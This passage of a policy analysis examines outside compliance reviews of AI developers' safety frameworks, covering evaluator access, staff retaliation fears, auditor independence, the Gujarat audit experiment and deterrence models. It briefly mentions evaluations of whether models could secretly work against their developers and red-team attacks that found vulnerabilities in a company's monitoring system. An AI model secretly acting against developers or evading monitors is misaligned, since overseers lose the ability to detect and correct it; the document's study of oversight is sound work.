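Krell is probably right about a full audit. He expects two auditors to make real findings in the areas they have time to reach and to learn little about the rest. This fits METR's report that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks of attacks on a narrow target, OpenAI's internal monitoring system.

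Six people might be enough for a compliance review. If they spend half their time on their own tests of the models, the other half is equivalent to three full-time reviewers, or 135 person-weeks over 45 working weeks. For a framework with 40 commitments, that allows more than three person-weeks for each, which is plenty for checking dates and signatures and adequate for reading a sample of logs. They would quickly run out of time if they also had to decide whether every risk argument was sound.

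### OpenAI's four engagements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September 2026 that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on the work: model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents, and discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible.

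The assignments are narrower than that list suggests. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects the terms:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. It will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. A second, broader assessment of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope.
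- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

All of this work is model evaluation, adequacy review or technical help. As thezvi points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He still welcomes the work, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to commission it. OpenAI links the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading AI executives signed with President Trump in September. The accord calls for independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work.

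Access to staff has caused the sharpest disagreement. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. It adds that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

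Apollo's team also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule serves the legitimate aim of protecting OpenAI from rumours and honest misunderstandings. But when Apollo requests attestation, OpenAI learns what somebody said, and with a short list of approved contacts, it may easily work out who said it.

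### Why staff may hold back

An employee who tells a reviewer about a missed safety test may get a manager or friend in trouble, or jeopardize a launch that the company badly wants. The employee may also be unsure what the confidentiality rules allow. Staying silent is safer for the employee, and a reviewer can't easily tell someone who knows of no problems from someone who is afraid to mention them.

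OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, drew attention to this issue around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak says the company told him orally that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR, but didn't specify what he had done wrong. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email.

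OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising safety concerns. It says that all three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also says it remains committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* adds detail that complicates both accounts. OpenAI was investigating a leak about the design of its Astra model, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood Research. METR had hired Greenblatt to help with the investigation. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages as a reason for their dismissal. OpenAI says it had not approved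 the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right, because a company could cite leaked secrets either to punish a real leak or to silence critics. The remaining staff's beliefs matter more to a reviewer. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that the three made the same point in a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. This evidence is second-hand and comes from people in a dispute with the company, but it is plausible. Even an employee who accepted OpenAI's explanation would see that contact with evaluators can lead to dismissal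 when the rules are unclear.

The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. An interview is private only if nobody from the company attends and the company isn't told who said what. As one safeguard, AI companies and evaluators have discussed having company employees watch embedded teams at work, but those employees would need to stay out of the interviews to keep them private.

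An anonymous channel run by the reviewer would let staff come forward without an appointment. It would protect them less when few people know the fact they report. If only three engineers knew that someone had switched off a filter, a report of it would narrow the search for the source to those three. The reviewer can reduce this risk by using the tip to decide which logs to request and then citing only the logs, as long as the request doesn't give the source away.

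More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter from evaluators that calls for protection from retaliation, among other conditions. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. The two proposals support each other, because it is hard to protect people for permitted speech when nobody has defined what is permitted. Anthropic lets staff share anything outside a few named categories, which is easier to follow than a list of approved people. This approach would be stronger if the company promised in its contract with the reviewer not to punish good-faith disclosures, and if someone outside the company settled disputes.

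### Security and cost

Each additional person with deep access increases the risk of a leak. Reuters reports that AI companies worry about embedded staff taking proprietary information to rivals. Evaluators that hold secrets from several AI companies are also attractive targets for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole an API key for public models (a credential for using them through software). In the second, attackers probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case.

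Other industries manage similar risks. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, possible buyers, product testing laboratories and specialists hired to break into their computer systems. They recommend borrowing one safeguard in which only part of the audit team sees the most sensitive material, on company premises and under a restrictive confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's use of its own hardware and METR's internal separation are based on the same idea. The companies and evaluators have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one AI company from working at another at the same time.

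These safeguards protect files better than ideas. A reviewer who sees a new model architecture can remember the main idea without copying anything, which makes Anthropic's exclusion understandable. But the three researchers OpenAI dismissed had been warning about architectures that would make a model's reasoning harder for people to read. If a framework promises that staff will monitor that reasoning, a new architecture could make the promise hard to keep, and a reviewer who cannot see the design may find out late. A company could reduce this problem by letting one or two reviewers read the design on site and report only whether monitoring still works, which would be less risky than showing it to the whole team.

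The comparison with banks is also limited because bank examiners have legal powers and banks cannot turn them away, whereas AI companies let evaluators in voluntarily. Confidentiality agreements and separate teams can protect a company's secrets equally well in both cases, but they cannot guarantee evaluators' access.

Deep access also requires money and staff time from both companies and reviewers. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to reduce the expense but not eliminate it. This is a serious objection to auditing every company at the highest assurance levels, but a weaker one to a compliance review, which mostly needs approvals, board papers, change logs and conversations with the people who did the work. Some of those records contain trade secrets, but far fewer than the code and training data that OpenAI has offered its assessors. OpenAI's November terms bar those assessors from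 Slack, where staff would probably mention a missed deadline.

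## Who chooses and pays the reviewer

The company that decides what a reviewer may read usually also chooses the reviewer, and it often pays the fee. A reviewer may lose the client by reporting broken promises, and a reputation for leniency may attract new clients.

Reputation pulls the other way. A clean report is worth buying only if readers believe it, so a reviewer caught approving a false claim could lose business everywhere. Suppose an honest report on the invented company Norvik would cost its reviewer a contract worth $3 million. A false clean report would cost the reviewer $20 million in other business, but only if the truth came out. On money alone, the false report pays if

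chance of exposure × $20 million < $3 million

which is true whenever the chance of exposure is below 15%. For many breaches of a safety framework the chance is probably lower than that, because outsiders cannot see them.

Few reviewers would reason so coldly, but the money can still affect their judgement. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies themselves. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. The paper also cites psychologists who think that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, however honest they mean to be.

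### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat in which audited companies no longer chose or paid their auditors. Since 1996, the state has required industrial plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor measures emissions in three seasons and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

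This system already had strong formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

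The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers used random assignment to place 233 of them under a new system and leave 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
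- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system and found that auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, the auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. Most of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious.

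The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new one. The improvement therefore did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

The researchers measured the plants' emissions about six months after the last audits. Plants under the new system polluted an average of 0.21 standard deviations less (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think those readings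 were genuine.

The reductions in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which were also the most likely to be penalized. The regulator issued a closure warning or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where it found pollution over ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where readings were less than one and a half times the limit.

However, the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The plants polluted less under more honest auditing, but they did not clearly meet the limit more often. Similarly, a compliance review that only counts kept promises could miss an AI company's progress from flagrant breaches to minor ones.

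### How far the result carries over to AI companies

The most useful lesson for AI companies is that the same audit firms behaved differently when their incentives changed. When a company names its reviewer, it therefore makes sense to ask what the reviewer would lose by writing an honest but unfavorable report, as well as whether the reviewer's staff are honest.

In the Norvik example, random assignment and central payment would shrink the $3 million that the reviewer risks by being honest, and repeat checks would raise the chance of exposure. But Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts only as a package, so we can't tell how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other, since auditors could pocket a higher fee if nobody checked their work. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers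 had no randomised comparison for it.

The results for emissions are harder to apply to AI. Gujarat's regulator had cut off utilities at about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study, so an honest report could lead to a severe penalty for a plant. An AI company that breaks a voluntary framework faces no comparable penalty. Better incentives might make its reviewers more truthful without giving the company much reason to change.

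The experiment also compared two kinds of audit, so it doesn't show whether having a review is better than having none. We also can't assume that the same reforms would cut false reports about AI companies by 80%. In Gujarat, regulators, auditors and plants all agreed beforehand that the audits were unreliable. There is no comparable measurement for AI reviewers, and if they seldom file false reports, the reforms would have few to prevent.

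Random assignment also needs a pool of reviewers. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms were working at the plants. AI has far fewer organisations with the necessary skills and access, and the same ones appear repeatedly. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a single risk assessment in which METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Repeat checks require something that can be measured again. Dated records are easy for a second reviewer to recheck, and perhaps more reliable to recheck than smoke, because an approval signed in March will still carry the same date in June. But a reviewer can't measure whether Anthropic has "strived" to avoid weakening a safety goal. Two honest reviewers might disagree about that, and paying for accuracy would then reward the first reviewer for guessing what the second would think.

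### Who could do the work

Homewood and colleagues list six kinds of organisation that could carry out a compliance review, as well as mixed teams. The table uses their examples, but its assessments are inferences from what these organisations normally do, since they do not appear to have competed on the same review.

| Reviewer | Expertise | Threat to independence | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms, such as KPMG and Deloitte | Strong on controls, sampling and formal reports, weaker on advanced AI models | They also sell advice to technology companies and their customers | Large |
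| AI evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research | Strong on models and safeguards, less practised at checking approvals and board papers | They need the companies' cooperation, and some need their fees | Very small |
| Consulting firms, such as McKinsey and Accenture | Strong on how large organisations work | They may earn money by helping clients adopt the models | Large |
| AI audit firms, such as BABL AI and Holistic AI | Familiar with audits of AI systems, less so with catastrophic risks | They may depend on a few clients | Small |
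| Security auditors, such as NCC Group and Mandiant | Strong on logs, access rights and theft of model weights | They want repeat business, and Google bought Mandiant in 2022 | Moderate |
| Law firms, such as Latham & Watkins and Freshfields | Strong on exact wording, interviews and evidence | They owe loyalty to the client, and legal privilege may keep findings secret | Large, but with few technical staff |
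| Mixed teams | Members can cover each other's gaps | The team inherits every member's conflicts | Limited by its scarcest experts |

All three packages that Homewood and colleagues suggest include a Big Four accounting firm. It works alone in the minimalist package, with an evaluation firm in the more ambitious one, and with domain experts in the comprehensive one. This is sensible because a compliance review consists largely of comparing records with promises. At Norvik, an accountant could find the missing signature on a test result. An AI evaluator would probably ask whether an engineer had left the biology filter out of one product, which an accountant might not think to do.

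A mixed team would need to decide in advance who signs the conclusion. If the accounting firm signs and the evaluators only advise, the accountants could tone down a technical objection that they don't fully understand. The assurance report could avoid this by stating which member checked each commitment and including any disagreement. Brundage and colleagues also recommend subcontracting and consortia where no single organisation has all the expertise, but if every team needs one of the same few evaluators, their availability still limits how many reviews can take place.

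### Financial and operational dependence

A reviewer depends on a company financially if ending the relationship would reduce the reviewer's income, and operationally if it would stop the reviewer from doing its work, for example by removing its access to unreleased models. Most conflict-of-interest rules deal with money, but current arrangements involve both kinds of dependence.

Anthropic has detailed conflict-of-interest rules for the outside experts who review its Risk Reports. The ban on financial interests covers the reviewing organisation, the people who conduct the review and everyone above them in their reporting chain. None of these people may be a relative, romantic partner or housemate of anyone at Anthropic. The rules also require reviewers to have incentives to be candid. One example of reviewers to avoid is teams whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely on" Anthropic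 and similar companies. The word "entirely" sets a low bar, since a firm that earned 80% of its revenue from AI developers could argue that it passed.

Anthropic also consults its board about the choice, but only the LTBT can veto it. This veto is useful because it can block a reviewer whom managers chose for being friendly. But the LTBT doesn't draw up the list of candidates and is part of Anthropic's own governance.

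All these rules apply to adequacy reviews. The compliance review clause sets no such conditions, so Anthropic could hire a firm to check its compliance even if the rules would bar that firm from reviewing a Risk Report. One added sentence could extend the rules to the compliance review.

METR has gone furthest in removing financial dependence. METR's *Featured Research* states that it does not accept compensation for its risk assessments. METR also refuses funding from AI companies and donations made by their employees or at their direction, so no single AI company could bankrupt it over a report. Other donations provide most of its funding. According to METR's *Updates*, it secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

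But METR uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from AI companies, which amount to free use of their models. With its new funds, METR could probably buy much of the computing time it needs on public models, but not access to a company's unreleased models or internal records. If a company withdrew that access after a damning report, METR would lose much of its ability to assess that company, even though it would keep its income.

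METR's work with several companies reduces this danger, as does its public profile, since people would notice if a company suddenly shut it out. METR also promises to disclose conflicts that it cannot remove. Still, even an unpaid reviewer may soften its criticism if it wants to be invited back. METR published four reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments between March and November 2026. By the fourth, it presumably knew where to look for problems, but it also had a working relationship with Anthropic to protect.

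Donors can create a bias in the other direction. Many donors to research on catastrophic AI risk already believe that the risk is serious, and an evaluator that kept finding nothing wrong might struggle to raise more money. Refusing company money therefore does not remove every financial pressure, though there is no evidence that this one has affected METR's conclusions.

Apollo Research, another non-governmental evaluator, generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market rate. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that a working evaluation industry should compensate evaluators fairly, at least until better mechanisms exist. Apollo refuses pay that depends on its findings, and it takes no miscellaneous grants or investments from companies it evaluates. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that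 company's evaluation. These rules prevent the crudest kinds of influence, but an evaluator may still hope that a client will hire it again. Apollo depends on its clients both financially and operationally, but its funding can grow with demand, whereas METR must persuade donors to pay for each expansion.

Accenture has much larger business interests in the companies its staff may assess. In September 2026, Anthropic named Faculty, an Accenture business, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture also makes money by helping other companies adopt Claude. Anthropic (2025) announced a multi-year partnership with Accenture in December 2025, including a dedicated business group and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. The two companies also planned to invest together in a centre inside Accenture that would design AI products for particular clients and industries.

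A report that alarmed Claude's customers could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, as Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes. That makes Accenture depend less on Anthropic, but just as much on businesses feeling comfortable with AI. Faculty's own evaluators may be candid, and Accenture could separate them from its sales staff. Faculty's announced work is also to evaluate models, not to check Anthropic's adherence to its safety framework. If Anthropic wanted Faculty to review a Risk Report, someone would have to decide whether the partnership counted as a "financial interest", which the conflict rules don't define.

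### Testing the remedies

Brundage and colleagues call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and for standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Both would be cheap. Disclosure lets readers discount a report, but it doesn't change the reviewer's incentives. Standard terms could do more, especially if they prevented a company from dismissing a reviewer midway or hiding the dismissal.

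The paper also urges work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. One option is a pooled fund that companies would pay into and someone else would use to hire reviewers. The Gujarat experiment supports central payment but did not test whether companies would contribute, because the researchers raised the money themselves. If contributions were voluntary, an AI company could stop paying after a bad report. Requiring companies to commit contributions several years in advance would make that harder.

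Finding enough qualified people to review twelve companies a year may be harder than paying for the reviews. If a compliance review cost $2 million (an illustrative figure), the twelve reviews would cost $24 million a year. The commitments METR raised in six months would pay for almost three years of them.

The small number of reviewers is an even greater problem when a third party assigns them. Suppose five organisations could review Norvik, but two have commercial ties to it and another is fully booked. The assigning body can then choose between only two, and Norvik can easily guess which it will get. Assignment would still help, because Norvik could not replace the reviewer for being too strict. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. A non-renewable three-year term would suit an AI company, because the reviewer would have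 time to learn its systems and would not have to win the next contract.

Making reviews compulsory does not by itself change who chooses the reviewer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an Illinois law, SB 315, that will require AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028. Gujarat's original system also required companies to commission independent audits, and produced the false readings that the experiment uncovered. Illinois will need some way to check the auditors' work to avoid the same result.

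Cooling-off periods address a different incentive. A reviewer who hopes to work for an AI company may use the review to impress it, and one who has just left may be judging friends or their own past decisions. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period between working for a company and reviewing it, in either order. This is a serious drawback in such a small field, because former employees know best where a company keeps its records and which questions it would rather avoid. Miles Brundage himself led two teams at OpenAI before he became head of AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing. A rule that kept people from reviewing their former employer for two years, but let them review its competitors, would preserve most of their usefulness.

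Under accreditation, an outside body certifies that auditors are competent and can withdraw the certificate. Gujarat's auditors were certified, but the threat of losing their certificates did not keep them honest when hardly anyone checked their readings. The United States went further in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which put auditors of public companies under a body that can investigate and fine them. A body that accredits AI reviewers would need similar powers to have much effect. Accreditation could also favour large firms that can afford the paperwork over small evaluators that understand the models. Its supporters may also have a financial interest in it. For example, the head of a firm that sells accredited assurance wrote a commentary on the subject in Fortune.

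Repeat checks require fewer new arrangements than most of these remedies. A second reviewer could re-examine a random fifth of the first reviewer's findings, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. For a framework with 40 commitments, that would be eight checks. If the first reviewer had wrongly passed three commitments, the second would have about a 50% chance of selecting at least one of them, well above the 15% at which a false report became unprofitable in the Norvik example. If the first reviewer had wrongly passed only one, the chance would still be 20%. These figures assume that the second reviewer recognises any wrong pass it re-examines and has no reason to protect the first. A company could agree to this in its next review contract, provided that somebody else picked the second reviewer and the eight checks.

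## How a review changes conduct, and what other industries measured

An honest assurance report does not by itself make a company keep its promises. The plants in the Gujarat experiment faced a regulator that could shut them down, but an AI company rarely faces anything comparable. A review therefore has to affect the company's conduct in some other way, or somebody has to attach consequences to the result.

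### Four routes to better adherence

A review could improve a company's adherence to its safety framework in four ways: staff may prepare for it, reviewers may discover problems, someone may escalate those problems to senior managers, and people may fear the consequences of a bad finding. These mechanisms affect different people at different times, and a review can succeed through one while failing through the others.

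A review can change a company's conduct before the reviewer arrives. Suppose a company learns in March that a reviewer is coming in June. Its staff run an overdue biology test, find out why a signature is missing, and write down a procedure that only one engineer knew. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies review themselves first to fix problems before the outside review begins.

The improvement may not last, though. Homewood and colleagues warn of "review-time behavior", in which employees change their habits around the expected date of a review. If Norvik's staff look at flagged conversations within 24 hours in May and June but take three days for the rest of the year, the company keeps its promise for two months out of twelve. One remedy is to tie the review to an event such as a model release, so that staff are most careful when the risk is highest. Companies will probably resist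 this, because the review could delay the release.

Discovery deals with lapses that nobody in charge knew about. If Norvik's engineers left the biology filter out of one product by accident, the managers only need someone to tell them. This doesn't require threats or publicity. A confidential review might work better, since staff and managers may be more open when the findings will stay inside the company. But discovery cannot help with a deliberate breach by the company.

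Escalation takes a known problem to someone with the power to fix it. A product manager who has postponed the filter twice to meet a launch date has little reason to tell the board, but a reviewer who reports directly to the board bypasses the manager. A reviewer can also report to somebody outside the company. King and Lenox write in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's own inspection body, twice passed its assessment to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Escalation inside the company achieves little if the directors already knew about the breach and approved it.

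Fear of consequences works on people who would otherwise knowingly break a promise. They keep it because they expect to be caught and to suffer for it.

### What studies of employees can support

Homewood and colleagues cite five studies of employees to support their claim that reviews increase adherence. They cite Neidermeyer and Neidermeyer (2005) on performance before an audit, and Tynan (2005) on what staff tell auditors but not senior managers. They cite the other three, Cardinaels and Jia (2012), Pilbeam and colleagues (2016) and Ewelt-Knauer and colleagues (2021), on accountability to peers, managers and auditors.

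This is plausible, but it supports less than the paper concludes. An employee who performs better while expecting an audit may stop once the audit is over. Employees who feel accountable may still not do what a framework requires, especially when a manager is pressing them to release a model quickly. The findings also concern employees, while executives usually make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model without the promised safeguards. An executive who chose the reviewer and can decline to hire it again has less to fear from it than an engineer does.

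Homewood and colleagues also cite research that suggests the opposite effect, including Ewelt-Knauer and colleagues again, on self-censorship, and Balafoutas and colleagues (2020), who found that employees may act dishonestly as a group when they share the rewards. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a model release or a rise in the company's market value could be such a reward. At a company where many employees own shares, close ties between colleagues could therefore make people more careful or keep a whole team quiet.

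These studies provide moderate evidence that organizations correct routine lapses when they prepare for a review and when the review uncovers problems. They provide little evidence about whether a review would stop a company from deliberately breaking a promise that is expensive to keep.

### When breaking a promise pays

A simple model of deterrence treats the company as a single decision-maker that cares only about costs. It keeps a promise if

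cost of keeping it < chance of detection × loss if caught

Suppose Norvik has promised to filter every product. Keeping the promise would cost it 10 units, mostly through a later launch, and a public finding of a breach would cost it 40 units in lost customers and goodwill. If the chance of detection is 20%, the expected loss from a breach is 8 units, so Norvik breaks the promise. A more thorough review that raises the chance to 50% raises the expected loss to 20 units, so Norvik keeps it. The two options cost the same when the chance of detection is 25%.

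A reviewer who examines a third of the commitments and recognises 60% of the breaches among them has a 20% chance of catching any particular breach, so that figure need not mean that the reviewer is careless. To reach 50% without becoming more skilled, the reviewer would have to examine five in six commitments.

If the finding stays private, Norvik's loss might fall to 5 units, from an awkward board meeting and some repairs. A 50% chance of detection then gives an expected loss of 2.5, and Norvik breaks the promise again. Even a reviewer who was certain to catch the breach wouldn't change the decision, because the loss of 5 is still less than 10.

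A private finding can still deter a breach if it delays something the company wants. Suppose Norvik has committed to delaying its next release until it corrects any breach, and that the delay would cost it 30 units.

| Review | Chance of detection | Loss if caught | Expected loss | Decision when keeping the promise costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited, with public findings | 20% | 40 | 8 | Break it |
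| Thorough, with public findings | 50% | 40 | 20 | Keep it |
| Thorough, with private findings | 50% | 5 | 2.5 | Break it |
| Thorough, with private findings that delay a release | 50% | 35 | 17.5 | Keep it |

Homewood and colleagues describe three ways a company could respond to a finding of noncompliance. It could delay nothing, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in every area. The actions could include training a model, using it internally or releasing it. The company would decide before the review which actions it would delay and, if it chose the middle option, which areas were key. Under the paper's minimalist package, the company delays nothing, and under the other two packages it takes the middle option. None of the packages requires compliance in every area, which is reasonable because a minor lapse, such as a missing date on a staff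 survey, shouldn't delay a safe model.

The threat of delay works only if the company expects to carry it out. The paper would let a company ignore findings it disagrees with, and it warns that a company in a hurry may make inadequate fixes. If Norvik could decide for itself that a superficial repair was enough, and so lose only 3 units to the delay instead of 30, its total loss would be 8 and its expected loss only 4, so it would break the promise. The delay should therefore continue after Norvik announces a repair, until the reviewer confirms it.

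A breach is harder to deter when the company has more to gain from it. If a rival is about to release a similar model, Norvik might lose 50 units instead of 10 by keeping its promise. A public finding that made it lose 40 would then be too weak, even if detection were certain. Better reviewers cannot solve this, because the consequence has to grow with the gain from the breach.

Norvik can also change the promise by deleting the clause. If it would lose 6 units through bad publicity, that is a smaller loss than keeping the promise (10) or risking a thorough public review (20). Stricter reviews could therefore push companies towards weaker frameworks as well as towards better conduct. A reviewer can make deletion less attractive by grading the year's conduct against both the old text and the new, which shows readers what the company avoided.

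The model leaves out a lot. A team that misses a deadline by three days probably didn't calculate whether to miss it, and the manager who gains from an early launch may not be the person who suffers when the breach becomes public. Private findings can also be more dangerous to a company than the model implies. Homewood and colleagues point out that a review could help to establish negligence in a later lawsuit if it showed that the company knew of a possible harm and did not respond appropriately. That gives managers a reason to act on a review's findings, but also a reason not to commission the review.

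Nobody appears to have measured these quantities for an AI company, so the model shows only which of them matter. Studies in other industries have measured what happened when outsiders started checking, both with and without legal backing.

### Inspections with legal force

The most convincing evidence that an outside check can change conduct comes from workplace safety in the United States, where regulators randomly choose some of the workplaces they inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

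The injury rate at inspected employers fell 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell 26%. Both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, run from 2.1% to 17.7% for the injury rate and from 8.3% to 51.3% for the cost. There was no evidence that inspections reduced employment, sales or credit ratings, or made firms more likely to close.

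Michaels (2012), who headed the federal safety agency at the time, wrote in *OSHA saves lives and jobs* that the 9.4% drop covered the four years after an inspection. He was defending his agency's work, but an average reduction over four years suggests more than a brief tidy-up for the inspector. It doesn't show whether the effect faded towards the end.

The same three researchers then studied a much larger federal programme, which inspected workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, covers 13,251 workplaces that entered the programme's lottery between 2001 and 2010. In the year of the inspection and the next three, the workplaces selected had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work.

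That result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Arnold Ventures calls the finding "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence". Only about 80% of the selected workplaces received an inspection, and for those the estimated reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. An inspection cost the agency about $3,400, so if the effect is real, the agency paid roughly $4,250 per serious injury prevented.

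The two studies suggest that inspections improve safety, probably by a few per cent at the most dangerous workplaces and perhaps more elsewhere. Unlike the Gujarat experiment, they compare inspection with no inspection. In the federal study, the injury figures came from administrative records rather than the inspectors' findings, so better detection could not be mistaken for worse conduct.

However, the workplaces without an inspection still knew that an inspector might come. In the federal study, 24% of those not picked by the lottery had an inspection within the following three years. The comparison therefore measures what happens after an inspection but misses most of the effect of expecting one. If that expectation makes employers more careful, the full effect of having inspectors is larger than either study shows.

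More importantly, these inspectors work for the government, check compliance with legal duties, and can start enforcement proceedings, whereas a reviewer hired to check an AI company's voluntary framework can only write a report.

### An industry that wrote its own rules

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme looks much more like a safety framework. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole industry, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30% to 14%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade association, created Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

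Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified activities rather than results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox observe that a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year and their chief executives signed the assessment, but nobody outside had to verify it. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

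King and Lenox examined 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They compared each plant's toxicity-weighted emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry. Members' relative performance improved more slowly than that of non-members. When they allowed for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. They therefore advised caution about claiming that the programme did harm, but were more confident that it had not helped its members improve faster.

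One explanation is that the programme attracted companies that wanted to hide poor performance. Firms with dirtier plants than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to join. King and Lenox describe how membership can act as a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike and lets a company claim after an accident that it had followed accepted practice. The industry as a whole improved faster after 1990, while members improved no faster than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it.

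In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticise parts of this work. Companies chose whether to join, so members and non-members may have differed in ways that affected their pollution. Few plants changed status during the period, which made the comparison within firms imprecise. The figures King and Lenox used to estimate yearly changes in output were also unreliable.

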